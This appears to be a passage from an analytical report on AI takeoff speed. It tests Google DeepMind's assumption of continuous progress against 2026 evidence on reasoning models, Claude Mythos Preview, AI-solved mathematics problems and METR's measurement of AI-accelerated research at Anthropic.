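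Another argument is that if brain size accounts for much of the difference between humans and apes, adding computers might bring unusually large gains in AI. AI Impacts replies that developers would already be using such an easy way to improve performance. Developers could also run huge numbers of copies of the first human-level AI, but they could run just as many copies of its slightly weaker predecessor, so copying would increase the effects of an existing jump without causing one.

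Yudkowsky's case rests on five factors that he described in two 2008 essays, which are included in a book of his debate with Hanson. In a cascade, one development sets off another. In a cycle, developments repeatedly feed back into themselves, as in a nuclear chain reaction. An insight makes many problems easier at once. Recursion occurs when an AI improves the process that produces its own intelligence. The last factor is unknown unknowns, which he called "magic". In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked how much extra intelligence an AI would gain by reinvesting its existing intelligence.

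Shah and colleagues expect all five factors to contribute to progress, but not to cause jumps relative to inputs. This answers the concern about cycles and recursion well, since automated research is itself an input. Insight is harder to dismiss, because a great insight yields a large gain for little extra input. Here they rely on their earlier argument that researchers divide the work and make the easiest discoveries first. AI Impacts adds that people have found many simple ideas before without causing jumps. It would change its mind if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple and if simple innovations did tend to cause jumps.

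Base rates are about the only possible reply to the concern that unknown unknowns could cause a large jump. Other technologies had surprises too, and the historical record already includes their effects. The reply fails if AI has kinds of surprises that other technologies lacked.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI will come before a very powerful one. This argument is useful here because it applies whatever the source of the improvement. But his forecast is about progress over calendar time, not relative to inputs such as compute. It could be right even if capabilities occasionally jump relative to compute, and progress could be approximately continuous relative to inputs even if his forecast is wrong.

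### New training methods and added techniques

The four claims make a good case that a company will not see a sudden jump in its models' general ability if it scales up a familiar training method in steps no larger than those already studied. They give less reason to expect gradual progress when a company changes the method. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of research has the same effect as an eightfold increase in compute. Even if all of that progress came from one discovery, the jump would be smaller than the gain from an ordinary tenfold scale-up. To match a thousandfold increase, a single discovery would have to equal more than six years of average progress.

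That makes a very large jump from a new method look unlikely, but an average rate can't rule one out. The same average could come from hundreds of small improvements or from a few big ones, and the chance of an exceptionally large jump differs greatly between the two cases. Grace lists the distribution of step sizes as another question that AI Impacts had not answered.

Another gap in the evidence is that Gadre and colleagues did not study techniques added after the main training. Shah and colleagues accept that including these techniques might reveal larger jumps, since they can add a lot of capability for little compute. However, Ruan and colleagues found that they could use weak models to predict stronger models' gains from chain-of-thought prompting, and from sampling several answers and choosing the most common one. Shah and colleagues also cite evidence that programming models solve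 steadily more problems as they make more attempts. So the benefits of a technique seem to grow smoothly with scale once somebody has discovered it, but the discovery itself can still be sudden.

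## Has progress stayed continuous since 2025?

Three developments have looked like jumps since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Scores on several measures of capability began to rise faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems at an unprecedented rate. All three were fast in calendar time. Google DeepMind assumes that progress will not be abrupt relative to inputs, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether these developments were, because companies publish so little about their inputs.

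### Reasoning models

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for a speed-up on four measures. Two already existed, Epoch's own capabilities index and METR's time horizon. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. It built a third measure from mathematics benchmarks of varying difficulty and a fourth from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming.

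Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. A single straight line represented steady progress. The others were a pair of straight lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), a line that could bend once, and five curves that steepen over time. The gentlest of the five accelerates only logarithmically, and the most extreme is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the earliest models and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the scores of models released over the next six months. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process, which is called expanding-window validation. Because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, and its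 main conclusions held in all of them.

The pair of lines, which allows for a one-off jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models, predicted best on every measure except WeirdML, where the single straight line did best. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the shape of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. Two straight lines would mean a faster but steady pace from now on, while a steepening curve would mean the pace is still increasing.

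The speed-up may also be narrower than it appears. The three measures that show it lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well. WeirdML, the one measure that shows no speed-up, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training models for those conditions. Progress may have sped up only on the tasks companies trained models to do. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

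A breakdown by company suggests that the new training method was responsible. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that the 2024 speed-up was really a speed-up of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept their old pace until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reasoning training simply reached Anthropic later. Many people instead credit coding agents that help with AI development, but if reasoning had doubled the industry's pace and agents had doubled it again, the pace should now be four times what it was, and it isn't. The data for a single company are sparse, so nostalgebraist's explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

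If it is right, much of the break comes from a surge in one input, the compute used for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so a company could multiply that amount many times over without greatly increasing its total. Progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget and each further tenfold increase becomes expensive. Epoch AI's study can't test this because it plots scores against dates.

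The study does show how hard it would have been to foresee the break. Nobody could have drawn the best-fitting pair of lines before the first reasoning model came out in September 2024, because that requires knowing which models are reasoning models. The study appeared 19 months after that release. A company that waited for statistical evidence this thorough before changing its plans would have trained several more models in the meantime.

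### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but did not release it to the public. The company keeps its own version of the capabilities index, which includes internal benchmarks. On its chart, Opus 4.6 appears at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15.7 points a year, so the new model made about six months' progress in two. By AI Impacts' formula, the size of the jump was

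8 ÷ 15.7 − 2 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.34 years

or about four months. That is tiny beside AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it matters to a safety team that sometimes plans only three months ahead.

The steepness of the new trend depends on where it starts. Anthropic calculated that its pace of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend changed with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it changed with Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. It also implies a gain of about 11 points in two months, while the chart seems to show 8, so it is a poor basis for predicting future progress.

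The model looks less unusual beside those of other companies. Epoch AI had not published a score for it, but Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders had converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161. OpenAI's o3 had scored about 147 in April 2025, and the industry's best score was rising by 14 points a year, so a model on that trend would have scored about 161 in April 2026. Todd had heard that an error in Anthropic's scaling made the converted figure slightly too high, but correcting it would not put the model ahead of the trend.

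The two comparisons are compatible if Anthropic had fallen behind on the index and then caught up. In that case, its safety researchers would have faced a jump that the industry as a whole did not. However, as a commenter on Todd's post observed, both comparisons start from Anthropic's measurements, and Epoch AI's test might have given a different answer. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, so Mythos Preview may have been further ahead on those than on mathematics.

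Saying that a model made six months of progress in two months has a deeper problem. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Eight points at the top of an index may represent much more or much less improvement than eight points lower down. Converting points into months avoids some of the difficulty, but it still assumes that a steady rise in the index meant a steady rise in ability.

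Todd considered several explanations for the jump. It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up after falling behind. Anthropic might also have trained an unusually large model, which would bring gains forward at a rate it couldn't sustain. Or models might have begun to learn general skills of planning and correcting their own mistakes, in which case an AI that can finish a task lasting weeks should soon manage one lasting months. A commenter doubted this last idea, because a junior programmer who can build a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a project lasting years.

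Todd also asked whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had started. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated 1.6 times. Todd reckoned that a 1.6-fold gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, far short of the threefold speed-up needed to make six months of progress in two. The AI available to Anthropic while it was building Mythos Preview was also weaker than the finished model. He considered a fluke or a large training run the most likely explanation, but could not rule out the others.

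Evidence since then is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the company's old trend. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR later measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, close to the lower of Anthropic's two April estimates. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. The jump now looks unlikely to be a pure fluke. A one-off gain from a larger model, on top of a moderately faster trend, fits both the later results and Opus 4.7's return to the old trend.

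Anthropic has not published the facts needed to tell whether this was a jump relative to inputs. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI, but kept the details secret. Todd took the model's price, about five times higher, as a sign that it was about five times larger. Greenblatt guessed that training took around 10²⁷ calculations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend.

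These clues support opposite conclusions. A model five times as large needs at least five times the compute if it trains on as much data. At the usual growth of three to four times a year, that increase takes 14 to 18 months. Anthropic would have made six months' progress from more than a year's growth in compute, which is not a jump relative to compute. But if its compute was on trend and one research discovery supplied the extra gain, there may well have been one. Counting research effort as an input doesn't settle the question, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much effort the discovery took.

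### The wave of solved mathematical problems

AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In September 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt recalled in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes a turning point in the spring of 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in a plane. This was the first time AI had solved a prominent open problem by itself.

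By mid-August OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten major math problems, and on 6 October the company released results on 372. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 through 2025, and the earlier record for one year was four.

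Since mathematicians resolved at most 31 of these problems in those 34 years, AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of at least

32 ÷ (31 ÷ 34) − 0.5 ≈ 34.6 years

Of the three episodes, only this one passes the ten-year threshold. But the formula measures the number of solved problems, which can rise much faster than the ability to solve them.

Counts of this kind also need care. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to Erdős's questions moved from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but the website's curators had only just found or checked the solutions. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in mid-August, found that the rate of solutions on the same website had risen in 2024 for reasons it could not explain. On five older lists of famous problems, it found only three that AI had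 helped to solve in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. The October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis have since made the acceleration hard to dispute.

The acceleration did not extend to everything AI was working on. In computer security, METR's note found a sharp rise. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 39 flaws by early August 2026, compared with six in all of 2025, and AI found at least 18 of them. But METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven measures of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, kept improving by around 50 rating points a year.

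METR suggests that people may have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws than on its other uses, that AI may suit some fields better than others, or that the data are worse for some fields. Companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, which is a serious possibility for algorithms that improve AI itself because rivals would gain from any disclosure. Public records of discovery are therefore least reliable on the inputs that matter most to Google DeepMind's assumption.

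### How smooth progress can produce a burst

A steady rise in ability can produce a sudden flood of results once it reaches the difficulty of a large stock of unsolved problems. If the difficulty of open problems follows a bell curve, then

share solved = Φ((ability − average difficulty) ÷ spread)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and the spread is one standard deviation. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems that it gave to its model. On the bell curve, a success rate of 9 per cent puts the model's ability 1.32 standard deviations below the average problem.

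If ability rose steadily by one standard deviation a year, the model would have solved two of the 4,000 problems two years earlier and about 41 one year earlier. A year later it would solve about 1,500. Someone who followed only the headlines would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even though ability had grown at a constant rate. The backlog adds to this effect because mathematicians had left these problems unsolved for decades, so the first system to reach a given level of difficulty could clear many years' worth at once. After that, the rate of new solutions would depend on how fast ability continued to rise.

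Programmers had noticed something similar a year before. Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that the models released in November 2025 were only incrementally better, but that this was enough to make many harder programming problems solvable.

The number of solutions also depends on the number of attempts. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that Astra had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the conjectures OpenAI tried, which would mean at least 200 attempts for its ten results. At a constant 5 per cent, going from 200 attempts to 4,000 would raise the number of solutions from 10 to 200 without any change in the model. By OpenAI's count, 63 per cent of the 372 results in October were full solutions, or about 234. That is 6 per cent of the problems tried, slightly above the upper end of the guess for August. AI systems had also solved 3 of the 50 open problems in the FrontierMath benchmark,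 which is also 6 per cent. These collections differ in difficulty, so the similar rates may be a coincidence, but they show how much of the burst could have come from trying more problems.

Making more attempts was cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Even if every failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI could have tried all 4,000 problems for between $400,000 and $4 million. Some earlier models could have produced a few of the results if anyone had asked. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that two other models, Sol and Fable, later constructed a mathematical object called a non-sofic group, one of Astra's ten achievements, through their ordinary chat interfaces. Knowing that a problem can be solved is a useful hint, so this doesn't prove that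 they would have done it without that hint in July.

Greater effort can't explain everything. By the time of Astra's results, OpenAI had tried the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, without success. About three months later, Alpöge proved the hypothesis with another company's models. One of October's results ruled out part of the region where a counterexample to the hypothesis could lie, but it did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and presumably took much more computing. Only 21 per cent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, so the models did not succeed mainly through what might have been an easier, more specialised skill. djbinder found a similar proportion in a wider set of AI results, slightly below the proportion for human mathematicians over the past decade.

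The bell curve is also easy to fit in hindsight, since one can always choose a spread of difficulties that makes an actual burst look like smooth progress. A proper test would give successive models the same problems and budget, and check whether the success rate rose steadily. Experts' surprise is another reason for caution. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens described the October result on the Riemann hypothesis as something he had thought was "complete science fiction". About a year before, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Jacob Hilton had predicted that superhuman mathematical AI could plausibly arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He was right about the direction but, if anything, underestimated the pace.

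### Benchmarks and everyday research

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the benchmark trends behind much of this discussion greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with the length of task that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, at a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI measured and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the estimated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

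Naam blames this mostly on the difference between benchmarks and real work. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so it leaves out much of the messiness of research. He also finds the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, an index can rise sharply while the AI's usefulness in the laboratory barely changes, and a company relying on the index would overestimate both the jump and the danger.

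The internal figures look especially low because they are based on an 80 per cent success rate. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. An AI can therefore be useful on tasks far longer than 12 minutes if someone checks the result. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its system could carry out some well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. That is compatible with a 12-minute horizon, because OpenAI was describing what the system can sometimes do, while the horizon measures what it does reliably across ordinary work.

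OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth in the length of tasks its agents can complete at lower success rates. In March the agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long, so the task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months. The mix of tasks changed, so some of that improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. The figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that progress outside benchmarks has been slow, though they don't contradict Naam's point about reliability.

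The internal data also show that the agents' abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

Naam's comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing less than OpenAI. This omission matters because Anthropic's models show the most recent break in trend. Better benchmarks may not fill the gap soon. METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

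### How the episodes fare on Google DeepMind's conditions

Shah and colleagues' approach can tolerate sudden gains that are not too large, too frequent or too general. None of the three episodes was clearly large enough to take a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Reasoning models brought a moderate jump and a faster trend. Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of trend on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6 per cent of the open problems it tried, which is remarkable but not reliable.

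The wave of mathematical results shows, however, how much an unreliable system can achieve when it can easily retry and a computer can recognise success. Conditions are similar in the search for software flaws. Anthropic reported that engineers with no security training had asked Mythos Preview to find a serious software flaw overnight and by morning had a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. This is the strongest candidate for a gain too large to count as continuous progress, but we can't tell from a few successes how often the model failed or how much worse its predecessor was.

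The frequency of sudden jumps depends on how one counts them. Reasoning models and Mythos Preview were 19 months apart, and the mathematics wave began within months of Mythos Preview. But if nostalgebraist is right, the changes of pace at OpenAI and Anthropic had a single cause that reached the two companies at different times. Someone observing the whole industry would then count one surprise where a safety team at either company might count several, since the team also has to respond to what rivals build. The intervals seem to be getting shorter, but three episodes are too few to establish a trend.

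The evidence best supports Google DeepMind's assumption on generality. The gains were largest in mathematics, programming and computer security, while WeirdML and the public record of better algorithms showed no comparable change. There are also some signs of the bottlenecks that Shah and colleagues expect to limit a narrow jump. METR's note quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of newly disclosed software flaws grew by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10 per cent. The difference may partly reflect a delay, since attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

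Meeting these conditions would make the gains tolerable, but it wouldn't show that they were continuous relative to inputs. For reasoning models, a surge in reinforcement learning and in computing at the time of use could explain much of the break. For Mythos Preview, the answer depends on its training compute and on an undisclosed research advance. For mathematics, it depends on how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their internal models and how much computing they used on each problem, including the failures. Giving evaluators privileged access has not made this evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other AI developers move faster.

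## When AI does the research: abrupt in time, continuous in inputs

AI systems that did the work of AI researchers could make capabilities jump within months. Shah and colleagues accept this, but they count research by AI systems as an input. If capabilities jump because the amount of research has jumped, approximate continuity still holds, even if a year's progress happens in a month.

Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety. AI systems would take over much of the planning and monitoring, so a leap that seemed abrupt in calendar time would be closer to trend relative to the amount of thought that went into preparing for it. They expect AI eventually to do the "vast majority" of the intellectual work in AI safety. They say their approach can be adapted to produce an AI safety researcher, though that was not its main purpose.

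The claim about capability is nearly true by definition, because it depends on what counts as an input. The claim about safety is a prediction that could be wrong even if capability stays continuous in inputs.

### A model of research that feeds on itself

Shah and colleagues explain the possible leap with a growth model from economics, which Erdil and colleagues applied to software in 2024. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let I be research effort. Then

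(1 ÷ A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort raises the growth rate. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, the growth rate less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work.

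Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. Better software gets more research out of the same machines, so I = cA. Substituting this and multiplying both sides by A gives

dA/dt = θc^λ × A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

The type of growth depends on whether γ is above 1, or equivalently, whether λ is greater than β. Economists call the ratio r = λ ÷ β the returns to research. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up research more than enough to offset the growing difficulty. Growth is then hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity on a finite date. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

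Suppose software efficiency, A, starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A^γ, so its initial growth rate is 100 per cent a year. If γ is 1.2, the solution is A = (1 − 0.2t)^(−5). The first doubling takes 0.65 years, each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite at year five. If γ is 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5. The first doubling takes 0.74 years and each later one takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, so the software is 32 times as efficient after five years. It takes 15 years to become about a thousand times as efficient, compared with 3.75 years when γ is 1.2. No real system would reach infinity, but the two cases would call for very different safety plans long before year five.

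Nobody has a good estimate of r for AI research. The best data come from computer chess, where Erdil and colleagues put r at 0.83, which corresponds to a γ of 0.8 if λ is 1. The standard error is 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is just over one standard error away. In four other fields, including computer vision, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Shah and colleagues conclude that an explosion is plausible and that Google DeepMind should prepare for it. They also cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. Some economists they cite expect far less. Nordhaus, for example, thinks growth rates of 20 per cent are at least a century away. His forecast is about the whole economy, though, and AI software could improve quickly even if the economy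 doesn't grow that fast.

The model's main weakness is that it leaves out the experiments AI researchers have to run, which need computers. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this omission makes the model overestimate growth. A simple correction assumes that thought and experiments matter equally and that the computing power for experiments is fixed. Research effort then rises only with the square root of A, and γ becomes λ ÷ 2 − β + 1. With the same λ and β as in the explosive case (1 and 0.8), γ falls from 1.2 to 0.7, and each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last. An explosion would now require r to exceed 2. The correction may go too far, since better software could reduce the computing power that experiments need, and companies keep buying more computers. The original model also leaves out that growth in computing power, so in that respect it underestimates growth.

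### The same growth plotted against effort

The explosive case looks much tamer when plotted against research effort. Let R be the total effort since the start, measured in years of work at the initial level. If λ is 1, the explosive solution becomes

A = (1 + 0.8R)^1.25

This curve is only slightly steeper than a straight line. Once R is large, ten times as much total effort makes the software about 18 times as efficient. When growth slows down, the curve is A = (1 + 1.2R)^0.83, and ten times the effort makes the software about seven times as efficient. Neither curve has a jump, and someone who saw only these plots could easily miss that the first describes an explosion.

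In the explosive case, the first doubling takes nearly eight months and uses slightly less than a year's worth of research at the initial rate. The tenth takes 68 days and uses 136 years' worth. If a tenth of the effort always went to safety research, it would get almost 14 years' worth during those 68 days, which is why Shah and colleagues think safety could keep up. But a manager would still have only 68 days to read the results and decide what to do next.

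### What METR and OpenAI measured in 2026

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether this loop has started. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

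The public evidence for this is mostly Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, which would make the acceleration partly an illusion. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

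METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but it considers this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. Anthropic's progress has therefore become steeper relative to training compute alone. It can be on trend relative to all inputs, as Google DeepMind's assumption requires, only if another input surged, and AI labour is the obvious candidate. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure but have to take the 80 per cent largely on trust.

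Anthropic's AI had not replaced its researchers. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although staff described "signs of life". The mathematician I. J. Good, quoted by Shah and colleagues, had expected in 1959 that no thinking machine would be really useful until it was close to setting off an intelligence explosion, which would leave very little warning. But research at Anthropic seems to have sped up well before full automation. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility of such an early speed-up.

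OpenAI's September report on research acceleration, which announced its automated research intern, describes the same change from inside the company. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI also had much more computing power than a year earlier.

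People still made the important choices. Agents mostly wrote code, fixed technical problems and monitored training runs, and high-level planning was a minimal part of their output. Their success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. OpenAI does not convert these measures into a rate of progress, and it expects progress to grow more slowly than they do.

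### How much research effort does AI add?

To judge whether capability jumped relative to inputs, we need to know how much the inputs grew. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms that use it well. Estimates in Google DeepMind's paper can illustrate the reasoning. Training compute has grown fourfold a year, which is two doublings, and better algorithms have added the equivalent of another 1.5, for a total of 3.5. If total progress becomes twice as fast, at seven doublings a year, while compute grows at its old pace, algorithms have to supply five of those doublings, 3.3 times as many as before. Under Cotra's own assumptions, algorithmic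 progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share.

Algorithmic progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now lets researchers do about ten days' work in one day. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about 12.

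The calculation also works in the other direction. If AI multiplies research labour by L, and one ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the rate of progress relative to the old one should be

(2 + 1.5 × √L) ÷ 3.5

Several figures could serve as L. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this much extra code implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. At OpenAI, there are 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, which gives a total of 4.1.

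| Measure of research labour | Multiple of human labour alone | Expected rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's minimum for Anthropic | 2 | 1.2 |
| Human and agent workdays at OpenAI | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimate | 12 | 2.1 |

If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration METR measured, it raised Anthropic's rate of progress to about 1.7 times its previous level. Using the minimum of 2 would imply that capability had grown much faster than the inputs, while using the staff's estimate of 12 would imply that it had grown more slowly. The measurements of AI labour are too inconsistent to show whether progress has stayed continuous relative to research effort.

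### Can the assumption fail?

Differences in the quality of AI labour make the problem worse. Suppose a new model produces an idea in one hour that a thousand copies of the old model would never have produced. If a company measures research effort in hours, the resulting gain is a huge jump relative to inputs. If it measures effort by what the research achieves, there can never be a jump, because any surprising gain means, by definition, that the effort was greater than anyone realised.

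Google DeepMind could avoid this circularity by choosing its measure in advance. It could record how long its agents work, how much compute they use and how often they succeed at a fixed set of research tasks. It could then use these records to forecast the next model's score, and state how large an error would count against continuity. Such a test could show that the assumption had failed early enough to be useful. Without such a forecast, Shah and colleagues can defend the assumption against almost any result that automated research produces.

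Automated research also makes it harder to meet the condition that inputs grow gradually, because research effort is an input, and automation would make it surge. A company could still keep the steps between models small by training and testing more of them, but it would lose some of the speed gained from automation.

### The case for a slower loop

Sceptics doubt that the loop is strong enough for any of this to matter soon, and Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside the companies gives one reason. If an agent is reliable only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, people have to check or redo much of its longer work, and their attention limits the pace of research. METR's result does not refute this, because it too covers well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and METR says progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

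OpenAI gives the sceptics another argument. As agents take over more of the work, the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power for experiments may also become a tighter limit.

Controlled experiments have also found smaller gains than people report. When METR (2026) studied experienced programmers in early 2025, they took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI. In a later study, programmers from the original group were an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI and new recruits 4 per cent faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero. These experiments used 2025 tools, and METR thinks the true gain may be much higher among the programmers and tasks that dropped out of the study. The results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but a good reason to distrust the factor of 12 that Anthropic's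 staff report.

Even so, events have gone against the more confident sceptics. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The sceptics' arguments are now stronger as reasons to expect the loop to weaken than as reasons to think it hasn't begun.

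METR's result also doesn't show that the loop will explode. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. A single doubling of the pace could be the first step of a compounding process or a one-off gain from better tools. METR has estimated how fast A in the growth model is growing, but the size of the explosion depends on γ. Estimating γ would require several years of data, or at least reliable figures for research effort.

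### Can safety research keep pace?

If Anthropic's models improve twice as fast, its safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each step. Google DeepMind's answer is to use AI to speed up safety research too. This could be easier than speeding up capability research. Safety projects that are mostly reading, reasoning and programming need fewer large experiments, so doubling their pace might take only about twice the labour, compared with Cotra's figure of ten times the labour for capability research. Companies can also decide how much AI labour to give to safety.

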